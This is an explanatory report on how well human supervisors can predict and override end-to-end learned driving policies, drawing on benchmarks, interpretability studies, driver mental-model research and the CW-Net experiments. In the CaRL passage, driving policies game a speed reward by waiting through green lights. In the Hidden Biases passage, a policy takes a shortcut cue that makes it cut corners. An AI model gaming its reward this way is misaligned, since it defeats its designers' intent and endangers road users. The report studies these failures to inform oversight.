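# Can people predict and override end-to-end learned driving systems?

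## What an end-to-end driving policy is and what its supervisor must do

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in data from a car's cameras and other sensors and outputs either a path for the car to follow or steering and pedal commands. "Policy" is the machine-learning word for a mapping from situations to actions. No engineer writes rules for the steps in between. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that run from raw sensor data to a plan or a control action. Differentiable means that when the final path is wrong, the training procedure can calculate how much each number inside the network contributed to the error, including those in the layers that first process the camera image, and adjust all of them together.

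End-to-end driving goes back to at least the late 1980s, when a research vehicle called ALVINN steered with a small neural network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes a network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a smaller image from a laser range finder, and had 29 units in the middle and 46 outputs for how sharply to turn. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the turning point for cars that people can buy to 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Most cars that use an end-to-end policy still need a supervisor, a person who watches the road and steps in when necessary. Whether the supervisor can foresee and correct what the car does depends partly on how the policy works inside.

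### One pedestrian, two architectures

The older design, the modular system, splits driving into separate parts joined by defined interfaces. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. Cameras, radar and often a laser scanner record the scene, and a localisation layer works out where the car is on a detailed map. The perception module finds a shape in the data and passes on a box around it, the label "pedestrian", a position and a speed. The prediction module forecasts the box's position over the next few seconds and places it in the car's lane in two seconds. The planning module applies its rules to the forecast and produces a trajectory that stops short of the crossing point. The control module turns the trajectory into brake pressure.

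An engineer who wants to know why the car braked can check the log at any of these interfaces. If the car failed to brake, the engineer can use the same log to find out whether the detector drew no box around the pedestrian, the forecast predicted that the pedestrian would stay on the pavement, or the planner had no rule that applied. Kapse counts this traceability among the main strengths of the design.

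A modular driving system that describes each object with a box and a label discards nearly everything else in the picture, including whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone or waving the car through. Mistakes in one module also affect the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a bad path. Chen and colleagues add that engineers tune each module to its own target (a detector to a detection score, a planner to safety and comfort), and a better score on one part need not mean better driving overall. The system also faces a practically endless supply of odd situations, called the long tail, for which nobody has written a rule.

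Given the same pedestrian, an end-to-end driving policy takes in camera frames and the route, transforms them layer by layer into long lists of numbers, and outputs a path that slows to a stop. The engineer can read the frames and the path. Between them there may be no single number that stands for "pedestrian" and no separate forecast, and there is no line of code about stopping for people. The raised hand may well have influenced the path, and the ability to use such cues is the attraction of the design. But the engineer can't look up in a log why the car braked. The engineer can erase the pedestrian from the recorded frames, run the network again and see whether the path changes, which gives real evidence about the pedestrian's effect in this one scene but not in others.

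Few real systems are as opaque as that. Chen and colleagues point out that an end-to-end system need not be one black box, and that several leading research designs keep recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning while training them all together. *Learned urban driving* (2019), from the British start-up Wayve, describes an early road-going network that also had readable outputs. It drove through a junction with traffic lights although nobody had coded any traffic-light behaviour, and its side branches labelled the objects in view, estimated their distance and tracked their motion.

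An engineer watching those branches could have seen the pedestrian correctly labelled. In Wayve's design, they ran in parallel with the branch that planned the path, and all of them used a shared internal description of the scene. A correct label therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the path depended on it.

Some manufacturers also keep hand-written software as a backup. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV product uses an end-to-end stack for the core driving and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. So readers can't tell from the phrase "end-to-end" on a product page how much of the car's behaviour an engineer can read or a conventional program can overrule.

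### Imitation first, then rare cases

Developers commonly train these policies in two stages, starting with imitation learning. A fleet of cars records sensor data and the human drivers' actions, and the network learns to reproduce those actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the network π proposes an action π(s) for each recorded situation s. A loss function ℓ(π(s), a) measures how far that proposal is from the human's action a, and training adjusts the network until the average loss over all the recordings is small. If people in thousands of clips brake when someone steps off a kerb, the network learns to brake too, without anyone having to program a definition of a kerb.

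Wayve did this with only 30 hours of driving data and then tested the result over 35 kilometres on two urban routes that were not in the training data. The team found that the mix of data mattered a lot. Most driving consists of going straight or sitting in traffic, and a network trained on unbalanced recordings learns to drive straight ahead at the average speed. They had to rebalance the data so that turns and stops counted for as much as cruising.

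Chen and colleagues describe two faults of behaviour cloning. One is causal confusion, in which the network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. For example, the car might appear to brake for pedestrians when it is actually braking because the surrounding traffic is slowing, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no other traffic. The other is covariate shift, in which small errors carry the car into positions that the human drivers never got into, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover. In either case, a long run of correct driving can mislead the supervisor about why the car drives well.

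The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out actions, often in simulation, and receives a score for the outcome. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers reward wider safety margins, smoothness and less need for human intervention. Simulation can supply events that a fleet seldom records, such as abrupt cut-ins, strange roadworks and pedestrians behaving unusually. Imitation rewards similarity to human driving, so the policy picks up human habits, but scoring outcomes can in principle push it past them. How far it does so depends on how well the score captures good driving and how closely the simulation resembles a real street, both of which Nebot and Berrio Perez name as open difficulties. The method's success is recent. When Chen and colleagues revised their survey in April 2024, they knew of no end-to-end driving results from reinforcement learning that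 could compete with imitation.

The supervisor has a small part in this training. Tesla used drivers' interventions as a training signal for version 12, and manufacturers send retrained models to the whole fleet as software updates. When a driver brakes, the intervention corrects that drive but doesn't change the policy in the car. It can affect the policy only through training a later version, which may also behave differently in other places.

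### What supervised driving leaves to the driver

The industry grades automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, which this report calls supervised driving, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch constantly and stays responsible. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a set area and under set conditions, and nobody inside has to watch.

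Supervised and unsupervised systems differ in who has to catch a mistake, not in how much of the driving the car does. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the newest supervised products, sometimes called "L2++" in the trade, as designed to perform the entire driving task from the choice of destination to arrival. Tesla offers both kinds of system. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes this footnote on its consumer product, FSD (Supervised): "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous." The same document lists robotaxis running without supervision in parts of Austin, Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities. If a private car misses a pedestrian, the owner is supposed to make up for it, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

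Product names have obscured the driver's responsibility. Germany's transport ministry objected that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading for a system that leaves the driver fully responsible. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, though the American name has not changed.

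Tesla's supervised system had 1.74 million paying users at the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to a Chinese report on the company's quarterly results (刘, 2026, *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*). More than three quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter had the system. By mid-November, eleven European countries permitted it, including Belgium and the Netherlands (Herger, 2026, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*). Italy endorsed it the following week, bringing the total to twelve of the European Union's 27 members, but approval for the whole Union was still pending (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*).

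Other Western manufacturers are only starting. In October, Rivian, an American electric carmaker, opened a programme for a limited number of owners in two states to try its Point to Point feature, and it plans a wider release in 2027, according to Potter in *Rivian Begins Invite-Only Rollout Of Its New Self-Driving Tech*. The first of these owners get the feature in December, according to Castillo (2026) in *Rivian Universal Hands-Free at One Year, Point to Point Next*. Mercedes-Benz already sells a system in China, built with the Chinese firm Momenta, and promises the version developed with NVIDIA to German and American buyers in the first half of 2027, according to its *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page.

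China has its own crowded market for driving systems. 金融界's *特斯拉三季度归母净利润同比降43%，马斯克称消费者今天能买到的车里FSD无真正对手* (2026) compares Tesla's price with those of Huawei's ADS, XPeng's XNGP and Li Auto's AD Max, and notes that BYD has put its own system into cars costing around 70,000 yuan. Readers can't tell from the brand names whether any of these systems uses a single trained network for planning.

In all these cars the supervisor's job comes down to four tasks:

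1. Anticipate what the car is about to do.
2. Notice when it is making an error.
3. Act on the brake, the accelerator or the wheel.
4. Have that action take effect while it can still change the outcome.

In the earlier example, the pedestrian is thirty metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres every second. Hard braking on a dry road needs roughly 13 metres, so braking must begin within the first 17 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to prevent a collision. The system may give no warning (a silent failure), in which case the only sign of the error is that the car does not brake. A supervisor who knows that this car normally starts to slow at once will find it odd when nothing happens, but one without that expectation may spend most of the 1.2 seconds waiting to see whether it will brake.

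A near miss from August 2026 is similar. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) relays a driver's account of a Tesla on FSD version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. This is one person's report and doesn't show how often this happens. Such a moment is hard to supervise because, until the car is quite close to the tracks, the driver can't tell whether it will brake late or not at all.

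Failures at these tasks also compound. In a hypothetical case, if a supervisor notices 90% of errors, responds correctly to 90% of those, and makes 90% of those responses in time, only about 73% of errors are corrected (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Anticipation is not a separate factor in this calculation because it affects the others. A driver who expects trouble at a particular crossing is already looking, with a foot over the brake. The last two tasks together determine overridability, meaning how reliably a supervisor's input changes the car's behaviour in time to matter. The input need not end the automation; Mercedes-Benz, for example, lets the driver adjust the steering while its system stays active.

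### Predictability, reliability and trust

Predictability is how well the supervisor can say in advance what the car will do, including when it will fail. A car that drives badly can still be predictable. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system sometimes obeys a lower speed limit outside the hours when that limit applies. If it did so at every such sign, the driver could always predict the error and would learn to press the accelerator there.

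Reliability is how often the car gets things right. A car might handle 9,999 of 10,000 railway crossings correctly and fail at the other for no reason anyone can identify. That car is very reliable, but its one failure is unpredictable.

Published safety figures for supervised cars measure the combined performance of the policy and an attentive human who corrects it, so they do not show how reliable the policy is alone. Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD (Supervised) engaged, against roughly 0.7 million for the American average. Nebot and Berrio Perez observe that this sevenfold advantage shrinks to 1.7 when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas, and that even the smaller figure depends on who uses the system and where.

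Trust is the supervisor's willingness to rely on the car. An owner who covers the brake at every crossing in the first week, but no longer does so after six uneventful months, trusts the car more, even though the software may not have changed. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that when a car behaves predictably, signals its next move and follows ordinary conventions, the driver's mental model (a working idea of how the car behaves and why) comes to match the car, and trust grows. This is plausible for everyday driving, which imitation learning copies, but much less so for rare failures. A policy that usually drives like a competent person encourages the supervisor to expect it to make the kinds of mistakes a person would, but neither stage of training ensures that its mistakes will be of those kinds.

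## Whether better driving costs human understanding

If a policy's rare mistakes need not resemble a person's, an owner might understand a very good car less well than a mediocre one. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. End-to-end policies drive better than older systems because they have learned behaviour that nobody wrote down.
2. Where nobody wrote a rule, nobody can look up what the car will do.
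3. The supervisor therefore has to learn the car's behaviour from experience.
4. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors, so supervisors seldom experience one.

If so, the better the car drives, the less its supervisor knows about when it will fail. The supervisor may still be getting steadily better at predicting lane changes and ordinary stops.

### Whether learned planners drive better

Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the recent gains to scale. They write that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to roadworks, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour without anyone having programmed those responses.

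Controlled comparisons are less one-sided. Many use nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. It scores a planner from 0 to 100 on factors such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and gives zero for any scene in which the planner is at fault for a collision. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored well, while planners trained by imitation scored poorly. A mostly rule-based planner also performed best in nuPlan's public competition when the car's own actions affected what happened next, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

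Learned planners have since caught up. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained one by reinforcement learning that scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 82.7 for the best imitation-trained planner they tested. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, give later figures, along with results on interPlan, a set of deliberately unusual scenes:

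| Planner | Where its paths come from | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned, by reinforcement learning | 93.8 | no result |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules applied afterwards | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | A choice between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

The best learned planner scored less than two points higher than the rule-based planner. In the unusual scenes, where learned behaviour ought to help most, every planner did badly, and FlowDrive did worse than the rule-based planner.

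Results also depend on how the other cars are simulated. In the standard test, those cars follow a simple car-following formula, and PDM-Closed extends that formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars that had learned to behave more realistically, and rule-based planners lost their advantage while learned planners improved. But rule-based planners can still improve. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a new one that clearly outperforms PDM-Closed.

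A larger limitation is that these tests compare planners, not whole driving systems. The planner receives a list of the surrounding road users and their positions, so it doesn't have to find a pedestrian in a camera image. It also can't use cues such as a raised hand, and the ability to use such cues is the attraction of end-to-end driving. The nuPlan results therefore show that written rules remain competitive at planning when the inputs are clean, but they don't show which design drives better on a street. Kapse notes that comprehensive direct comparisons of the two designs are missing.

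Mosaic only partly reconciles performance with human understanding. At each step, its two planners each propose a path, a checker rejects any path likely to cause a collision, and a scoring formula picks the better of what remains. An engineer can look up which proposal won and why. The learned planner won outright in 18.6% of steps and also supplied the path in the 52.6% where the two tied. In these steps, about 71% of the total, the engineer can trace why the system accepted the path but not why the network proposed it.

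### Whether readable parts make a car drive worse

Researchers have several ways to look inside a network that contains no written rules. One is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the policy's internal numbers as a combination of patterns. Only a few patterns are active at once, so a person is more likely to be able to say what each one represents.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, added one to a planner that scores candidate paths. They found that patterns for "car ahead" influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because a stopped car in front often means a red light. In a second planner, removing the rear camera's image did not change the patterns. An engineer would want to know both findings and could not have learned them from a test score.

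Adding the readable layer lowered the first planner's driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drop is weak evidence that making a planner easier to understand worsens its driving, because layers of the same type but different sizes gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, and the best of these beat the original planner. Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three patterns that seemed to do harm, and the score rose to 0.593. The car stayed on the road more reliably but made less progress along its route.

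Other results also suggest that better driving need not make a planner harder to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a planner with a single front camera whose paths deviated from the human driver's by 1.40 metres on average, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 for three competitors. The team extracted patterns that they could name and use to steer the planner's output, and feeding those patterns back into the planner improved its performance.

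In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a camera-based network with an added reward for internal features that respond to different parts of the image. Its driving score in the CARLA simulator rose from 53 to 62. Heat maps of the network's activity also covered more of the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights in view (30% of their area instead of 9% in one simulated town). A heat map shows which parts of the image matter, but not what the network does with them.

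Making a system's output more readable can worsen its driving, but how much can depend on the engineering. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger split an output that mixed path and speed into a path and a set of probabilities for different speeds. The driving score fell from 49 to 40 when the car drove at the most probable speed, but was 50 when it drove at the average of the speeds, weighted by their probabilities.

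There is little evidence that a readable network must drive worse. But even a readable network does not give people a complete set of rules for how the car will behave. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every pattern a clear meaning, and an engineer who knows which named pattern influenced one decision still can't be sure what the car will do next time.

### The engineer's understanding and the driver's

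Replacing rules with a network doesn't directly reduce drivers' understanding of the system, because they never got that understanding from the rules. Owners of cars with modular systems don't read the planner's code either, and many misunderstand much simpler equipment, such as adaptive cruise control, which only holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024), in *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?*, cite evidence that drivers are often uninformed about their cars' assistance systems and have poor mental models of them.

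Drivers can lose advance warning of what a system can't handle. The 2023 PDM planner, for example, does not change lanes. Its engineers know this because they designed it that way, and they could tell owners in one sentence of the manual. The engineers of an end-to-end policy can list the failures found in testing, but they can't identify the rest by examining the network. For those, they can only advise owners to keep watching the road.

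### Whether training on human driving makes the car familiar

Someone who has spent twenty years among human drivers already knows something about how a policy that copies them will behave. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect imitation to produce natural lane positions and socially acceptable merging and yielding, and they think this is why such cars feel natural to ride in. If they are right, the supervisor already has most of the necessary experience before the first drive.

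This reply works less well for errors, since a policy can copy people's actions while relying on the wrong cues. In *Hidden Biases*, Jaeger and colleagues studied policies that received points along the route, about 30 metres apart on average. The policies had learned to steer straight at the next point whenever they strayed off course. This usually brought the car back to the middle of its lane, which improved its results, but when the next point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner into the opposing lane. One policy also drew a map of the road as a side output, and the map was quite accurate at the moment the planned path left the lane. A passenger who had seen the car make many correct turns would still have had no reason to expect the swerve.

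Reinforcement learning weakens the reply further, since it rewards results rather than resemblance to people. In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues describe an older reward that the car received at every moment for travelling at the "right" speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward. Because red phases in the simulator are long and green ones short, some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights, which experience with human drivers would not lead anyone to expect.

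The team's replacement reward increases with progress along the route and is reduced for lesser offences such as speeding. A collision ends the drive. This design removes the incentive to wait. The team also writes that the reward "only specifies what to do, not how to do it", so it gives the policy no particular reason to drive like a human. GIGAFLOW, the highest-scoring purely learned planner in the table above, was trained entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation.

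Developers commonly start by training the driving policies in cars on sale to imitate human drivers, and they can reward conventional driving during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a car drive in unfamiliar ways. But how familiar its driving remains depends on the rewards the developer chooses, which a supervisor can't see.

### How rarely a driver sees an error

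Suppose that critical errors occur at random, on average once every *d* miles. The chance that a driver who covers *m* miles sees none is e^(−m/d). At one error per 10,000 miles, a driver who covers 3,000 miles has a 74% chance of seeing none. If errors become ten times rarer, that chance rises to 97%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the driver would need to cover about 30,000 miles at the original error rate and 300,000 at the lower one.

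Seeing one error doesn't teach the driver about the others, either. If the first system's errors divide evenly into ten kinds, a driver has about a 3% chance of seeing any particular kind within 3,000 miles. Real errors also cluster. Someone whose commute includes a junction the car handles badly will learn about it within a week, but for the same average error rate, clustering means that even more of the other drivers will have seen no errors at all.

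Drivers form their picture of a system long before they are likely to see it make a critical error. A doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports a study in which fifteen people drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times along the same route over two months. The study also appears in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues. Learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 kilometres, or 115 miles. At one critical error per 10,000 miles, a driver has only about a 1% chance of seeing one in that distance. An end-to-end policy does far more than cruise control, so drivers may take longer to learn it, but they would have to take a great deal longer before they were likely to see a critical error while learning.

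All fifteen had read about the system's limits in the owner's manual beforehand, but the limits they didn't run into tended to fade from their mental models. In a simulator study also described in the thesis, 51 people drove the same system after reading a correct description, one that left out its problems, or one that listed problems that never occurred. By their second drive, people in the last group were already less alert to the supposed problems. They were right to discount those warnings, but a driver can't tell a false warning from a true warning about a very rare failure, because in both cases nothing happens for months.

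This matters because mental models can affect how drivers react when a system fails, as Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*. In that study, users' trust in the system did not affect their reactions.

A manufacturer could learn much more than any one driver about how its cars fail, and could tell the owners. If Tesla's 1.74 million paying users each drove 3,000 miles at one critical error per 100,000 miles, they would encounter about 52,000 critical errors in total, but 97% of users would encounter none. Since people tend to forget what they have only read, the thesis recommends repeating this information periodically, for instance on the car's display.

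### Bainbridge's ironies and what is left of the trade-off

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how designers in chemical plants and on flight decks automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. Yet operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results, and automation takes away that opportunity. Bainbridge suspected that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run the plant by hand, skills that later generations would not have. Supervised self-driving cars may likewise rely on the skills of drivers who learned in ordinary cars.

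She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An industrial plant can pay for simulator sessions, but a car owner typically gets a manual and a software update.

Bainbridge also described the trade-off between capability and understanding as a design requirement. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". But she was writing about machines that followed explicit rules. When failures are rare, supervisors get little experience with them whether the planner is a network or a list of instructions, so the fourth premise is not a reason to prefer modular cars.

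Better driving therefore doesn't always reduce human understanding. A network can have readable parts without driving worse, and an owner can learn a car's everyday behavior well. But a narrower version of the argument holds, because people who supervise any reliable system get little experience with its failures, and with an end-to-end policy, engineers are also less able to make up for this by predicting where it will fail.

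Even this narrower version of the argument doesn't show that better cars are more dangerous. Suppose a system makes ten critical errors in 100,000 miles and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through. If the system improves to one error in that distance, the result is no worse even if the supervisor catches nothing. If it improves only to five errors, more than one gets through when the supervisor catches fewer than 80%. The danger is greatest when a system has improved enough for people to stop expecting errors but not enough to drive safely without supervision.

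No published experiment appears to have compared how well drivers predict end-to-end and modular systems, so how much the architecture itself adds to the problem is unknown. The closest experiment, with a system called CW-Net, tested whether explanations help people predict a learned planner. A direct comparison would need two cars that make errors equally often. Otherwise, drivers might predict the end-to-end car less accurately simply because they had seen it make fewer mistakes.

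## Predictability: knowing what the car will do and when it will fail

Predicting a car can mean three different things, and a supervisor can be good at one of them and poor at the others:

1. Manoeuvre prediction is saying what the car will do in the next few seconds, such as stop, pull out or change lane.
2. Failure prediction is saying under what conditions the car will do something wrong.
3. Counterfactual prediction is saying what the car would do if the scene were different in some respect, for example if the pedestrian at the kerb were a cyclist.

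Predicting manoeuvres lets a supervisor notice when the car departs from its usual behaviour. Predicting failures tells the supervisor where to be ready to take over. Because no scene repeats exactly, counterfactual prediction helps the supervisor apply experience from one street to another.

### Scoring a supervisor's predictions

An experimenter can pause a recording and ask participants how likely the car is to make each manoeuvre, say 80% that it stops and 20% that it goes. The Brier score then measures their accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a perfect forecaster scores 0.

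A person can get a nearly perfect Brier score without any ability to predict failures. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, quote a Tesla owner who had driven through certain junctions "a hundred times". The owner said the car behaved the same way 98 times and then "out of the blue" did something different. If the owner had forecast the usual behaviour with 98% confidence on every pass, the score would have been about 0.02, where 0 is perfect, even though the forecast would have been the same on the two unusual passes as on the others.

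To test whether people can predict failures, an experimenter needs a set of situations that includes some the car gets wrong. The experimenter asks people to pick those out, then measures what share of the real failures they picked and what share of the other situations they picked by mistake. Both measures are necessary because someone who flags every situation catches every failure without knowing anything about the car. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) represent a person's knowledge of when the AI is right as a function m(x), which is true if the person trusts the AI on input x and false otherwise. The more closely m matches the AI's actual performance, the better the person knows when to step in.

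To test counterfactual prediction, the experimenter asks people what the car would do if, for example, a parked van were gone, then removes the van and reruns the scene on a test track or in a simulator. Some of the changes should have no effect on the car's behavior, because otherwise people could score well by always predicting a difference.

Ordinary driving gives drivers very uneven practice at these three skills. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) treats the mental model as a prediction model, which the driver corrects by comparing what the vehicle does with what they expected. Drivers can constantly check their manoeuvre predictions this way. They can seldom check failure predictions, because failures are rare, and almost never counterfactual ones, because they see only the scene that occurred.

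### CW-Net: a planner that must decide through named concepts

The fullest attempt to improve people's predictions of a real self-driving car is *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. The team started with a planner trained on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring function from examples of good driving. One part of the planner's network generates candidate paths, and another combines each path with a description of the scene into a list of numbers, z. A final reward layer turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human would drive, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

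Nobody can read the list z, so nobody can say why one path outscored another. The team's method, CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network), replaces the final reward layer with two new layers:

- A concept classifier C turns z into probabilities for named types of scene, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist".
- A new reward layer R′ scores the path from those probabilities alone, so the score is R′(C(z)).

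The team trained the classifier on labelled scenes and trained the new reward layer to favour the same paths as the original planner. They kept the rest of the network frozen.

The new reward layer receives only the concept values, so those values must have determined the choice of path. This makes them a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what actually produced the action. Wayve's side branches labelled objects in parallel with the planner, so their labels weren't guaranteed to be faithful. CW-Net's candidate paths, however, still come from a part of the network that nobody can interpret. And while CW-Net can show that the car stopped because the scene resembled the stopped-vehicle scenes in its training data, it can't show why the network treated them as similar.

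Driving performance hardly changed, with every score in the nuPlan simulator staying within 1% of the original planner's. The classifier was weak, with an average accuracy of 54%. Its recall was 77%, the share of real instances of a concept that it detected. Its precision was 23%, meaning that most of the instances it reported were not real.

A driver who read the display as a list of what was on the road would often be misled. A wrong label can still be useful as a record of what went into the planner's choice, because it may explain a wrong action. But the planner drives as well as before even though its labels are so often wrong, so the reward layer may be using the concept values as a kind of code, in which "close to cyclist" carries information that has little to do with cyclists. The values would still cause the choice, but their names would not explain it well.

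### Parked cars and a phantom vehicle

The team then installed CW-Net in a real car. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel. The dashboard showed the concept values as percentages beside a map of detected objects and the planned path. All the tests in the 2024 paper took place on a closed course or a private lot.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "Close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver manually drove away from them and engaged self-driving again, the value fell and the car set off.

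This is the weakest of the three road cases because moving the car changed its position relative to everything else, not just the parked vehicles. The team also used a variant of the CW-Net architecture described above.

In the next case, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. As a proper counterfactual test, the team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. The concept value and the speed were almost the same as before. On a measure of distance between two runs, they differed by 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

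While the cone was there, the driver could have predicted every one of these stops and still been wrong about what the car would do without it. Removing the cone showed that it wasn't the cause, and the display suggested that the car was misclassifying something there as a stopped vehicle. The driver still didn't know what that something was, so they couldn't say where else the car would do this.

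### The cyclist the planner ignored

In the cyclist tests, the driver approached a cyclist and engaged self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped reliably, but the value for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually became aware of this and began to hand over control at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. Separate rule-based software in the car had overridden the planner and braked. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, this emergency procedure took effect when the car got too close.

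The driver could not have discovered the problem by watching the car. It would stop for cyclists whether the planner took account of them or ignored them and a backup stopped the car. Ten more successful stops would therefore not help the driver tell which was true, though they would probably make the driver more comfortable with the false belief that the planner takes account of cyclists.

The two beliefs lead to different predictions about scenes the driver hasn't seen yet, such as a faster approach or a cyclist who comes into view late. A planner that accounts for the cyclist can start slowing early, but a backup that acts only when the car is close has less room to stop. A driver with the wrong belief would count on a safety margin that didn't exist. The backup rules protected the cyclist, but because they worked every time, they also hid the fault from the driver who was supposed to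 watch for it.

The display gave the driver a reason for suspicion but no explanation. With a recall of 77%, the classifier misses almost a quarter of real instances, so the low value might have been a classifier error. The driver also could not tell from the percentages that a backup was braking the car.

Engineers found the cause because this planner isn't end-to-end. It receives a list of detected objects, so they could see the cyclist on the list and then check that the planner had no input for it. An end-to-end policy might ignore cyclists just as completely, but it would have no such list where anyone could find the gap. Kenny and colleagues write that their method works with any trained network, but their road tests don't show how well it would work with one that takes camera images as input.

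The faults in these tests were also unusually easy to study. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. It stopped at the same cone on every run, so the researchers could form a hypothesis and test it on another run. They could not repeat a failure on the road this way if it happened only once in 10,000 miles.

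### From agreement to forecasting

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three cases online for 120 participants to test whether other people would respond as the safety driver did. One group received the CW-Net explanations and the other received generic explanations of about the same length. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for instance that the cone had caused the stop. The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference (Cohen's d of 1.58).

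Ratings in the CW-Net group also varied almost twice as much (a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.89), so the explanations seem to have persuaded some people far more than others. The study measured agreement rather than the ability to forecast, so people who stopped blaming the cone may not have learned where the car will stop next.

*Nature* published a later version of the work on 2 September 2026, with studies that did test prediction. Participants watched real driving situations from Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study of nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another study that analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering.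 In the second study, the concept explanations improved predictions even during surprising events.

This is better evidence than the agreement ratings, although it mainly concerns manoeuvre prediction. In the public-road recordings for the 99-participant study, a person was driving the car, so the study is a less direct test of how well people predict what a planner will do when it is in control. No one has shown that the explanations prevent crashes, either.

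Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, according to the team's project page, which The Rundown cites. A supervisor with 1.2 seconds to brake for a pedestrian can't stop to read percentages. The safety driver in the cyclist tests benefited in a different way, by noticing a pattern over several runs and starting the next one more slowly.

### Watching the road and the car at once

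Owners of supervised cars have to learn how their cars behave without CW-Net. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. One, a software developer, described using the system as "almost 2 sets of drivers". He said it requires a different kind of alertness from normal driving, because he has to follow the traffic and also "monitor the car to make sure it's not making any mistakes".

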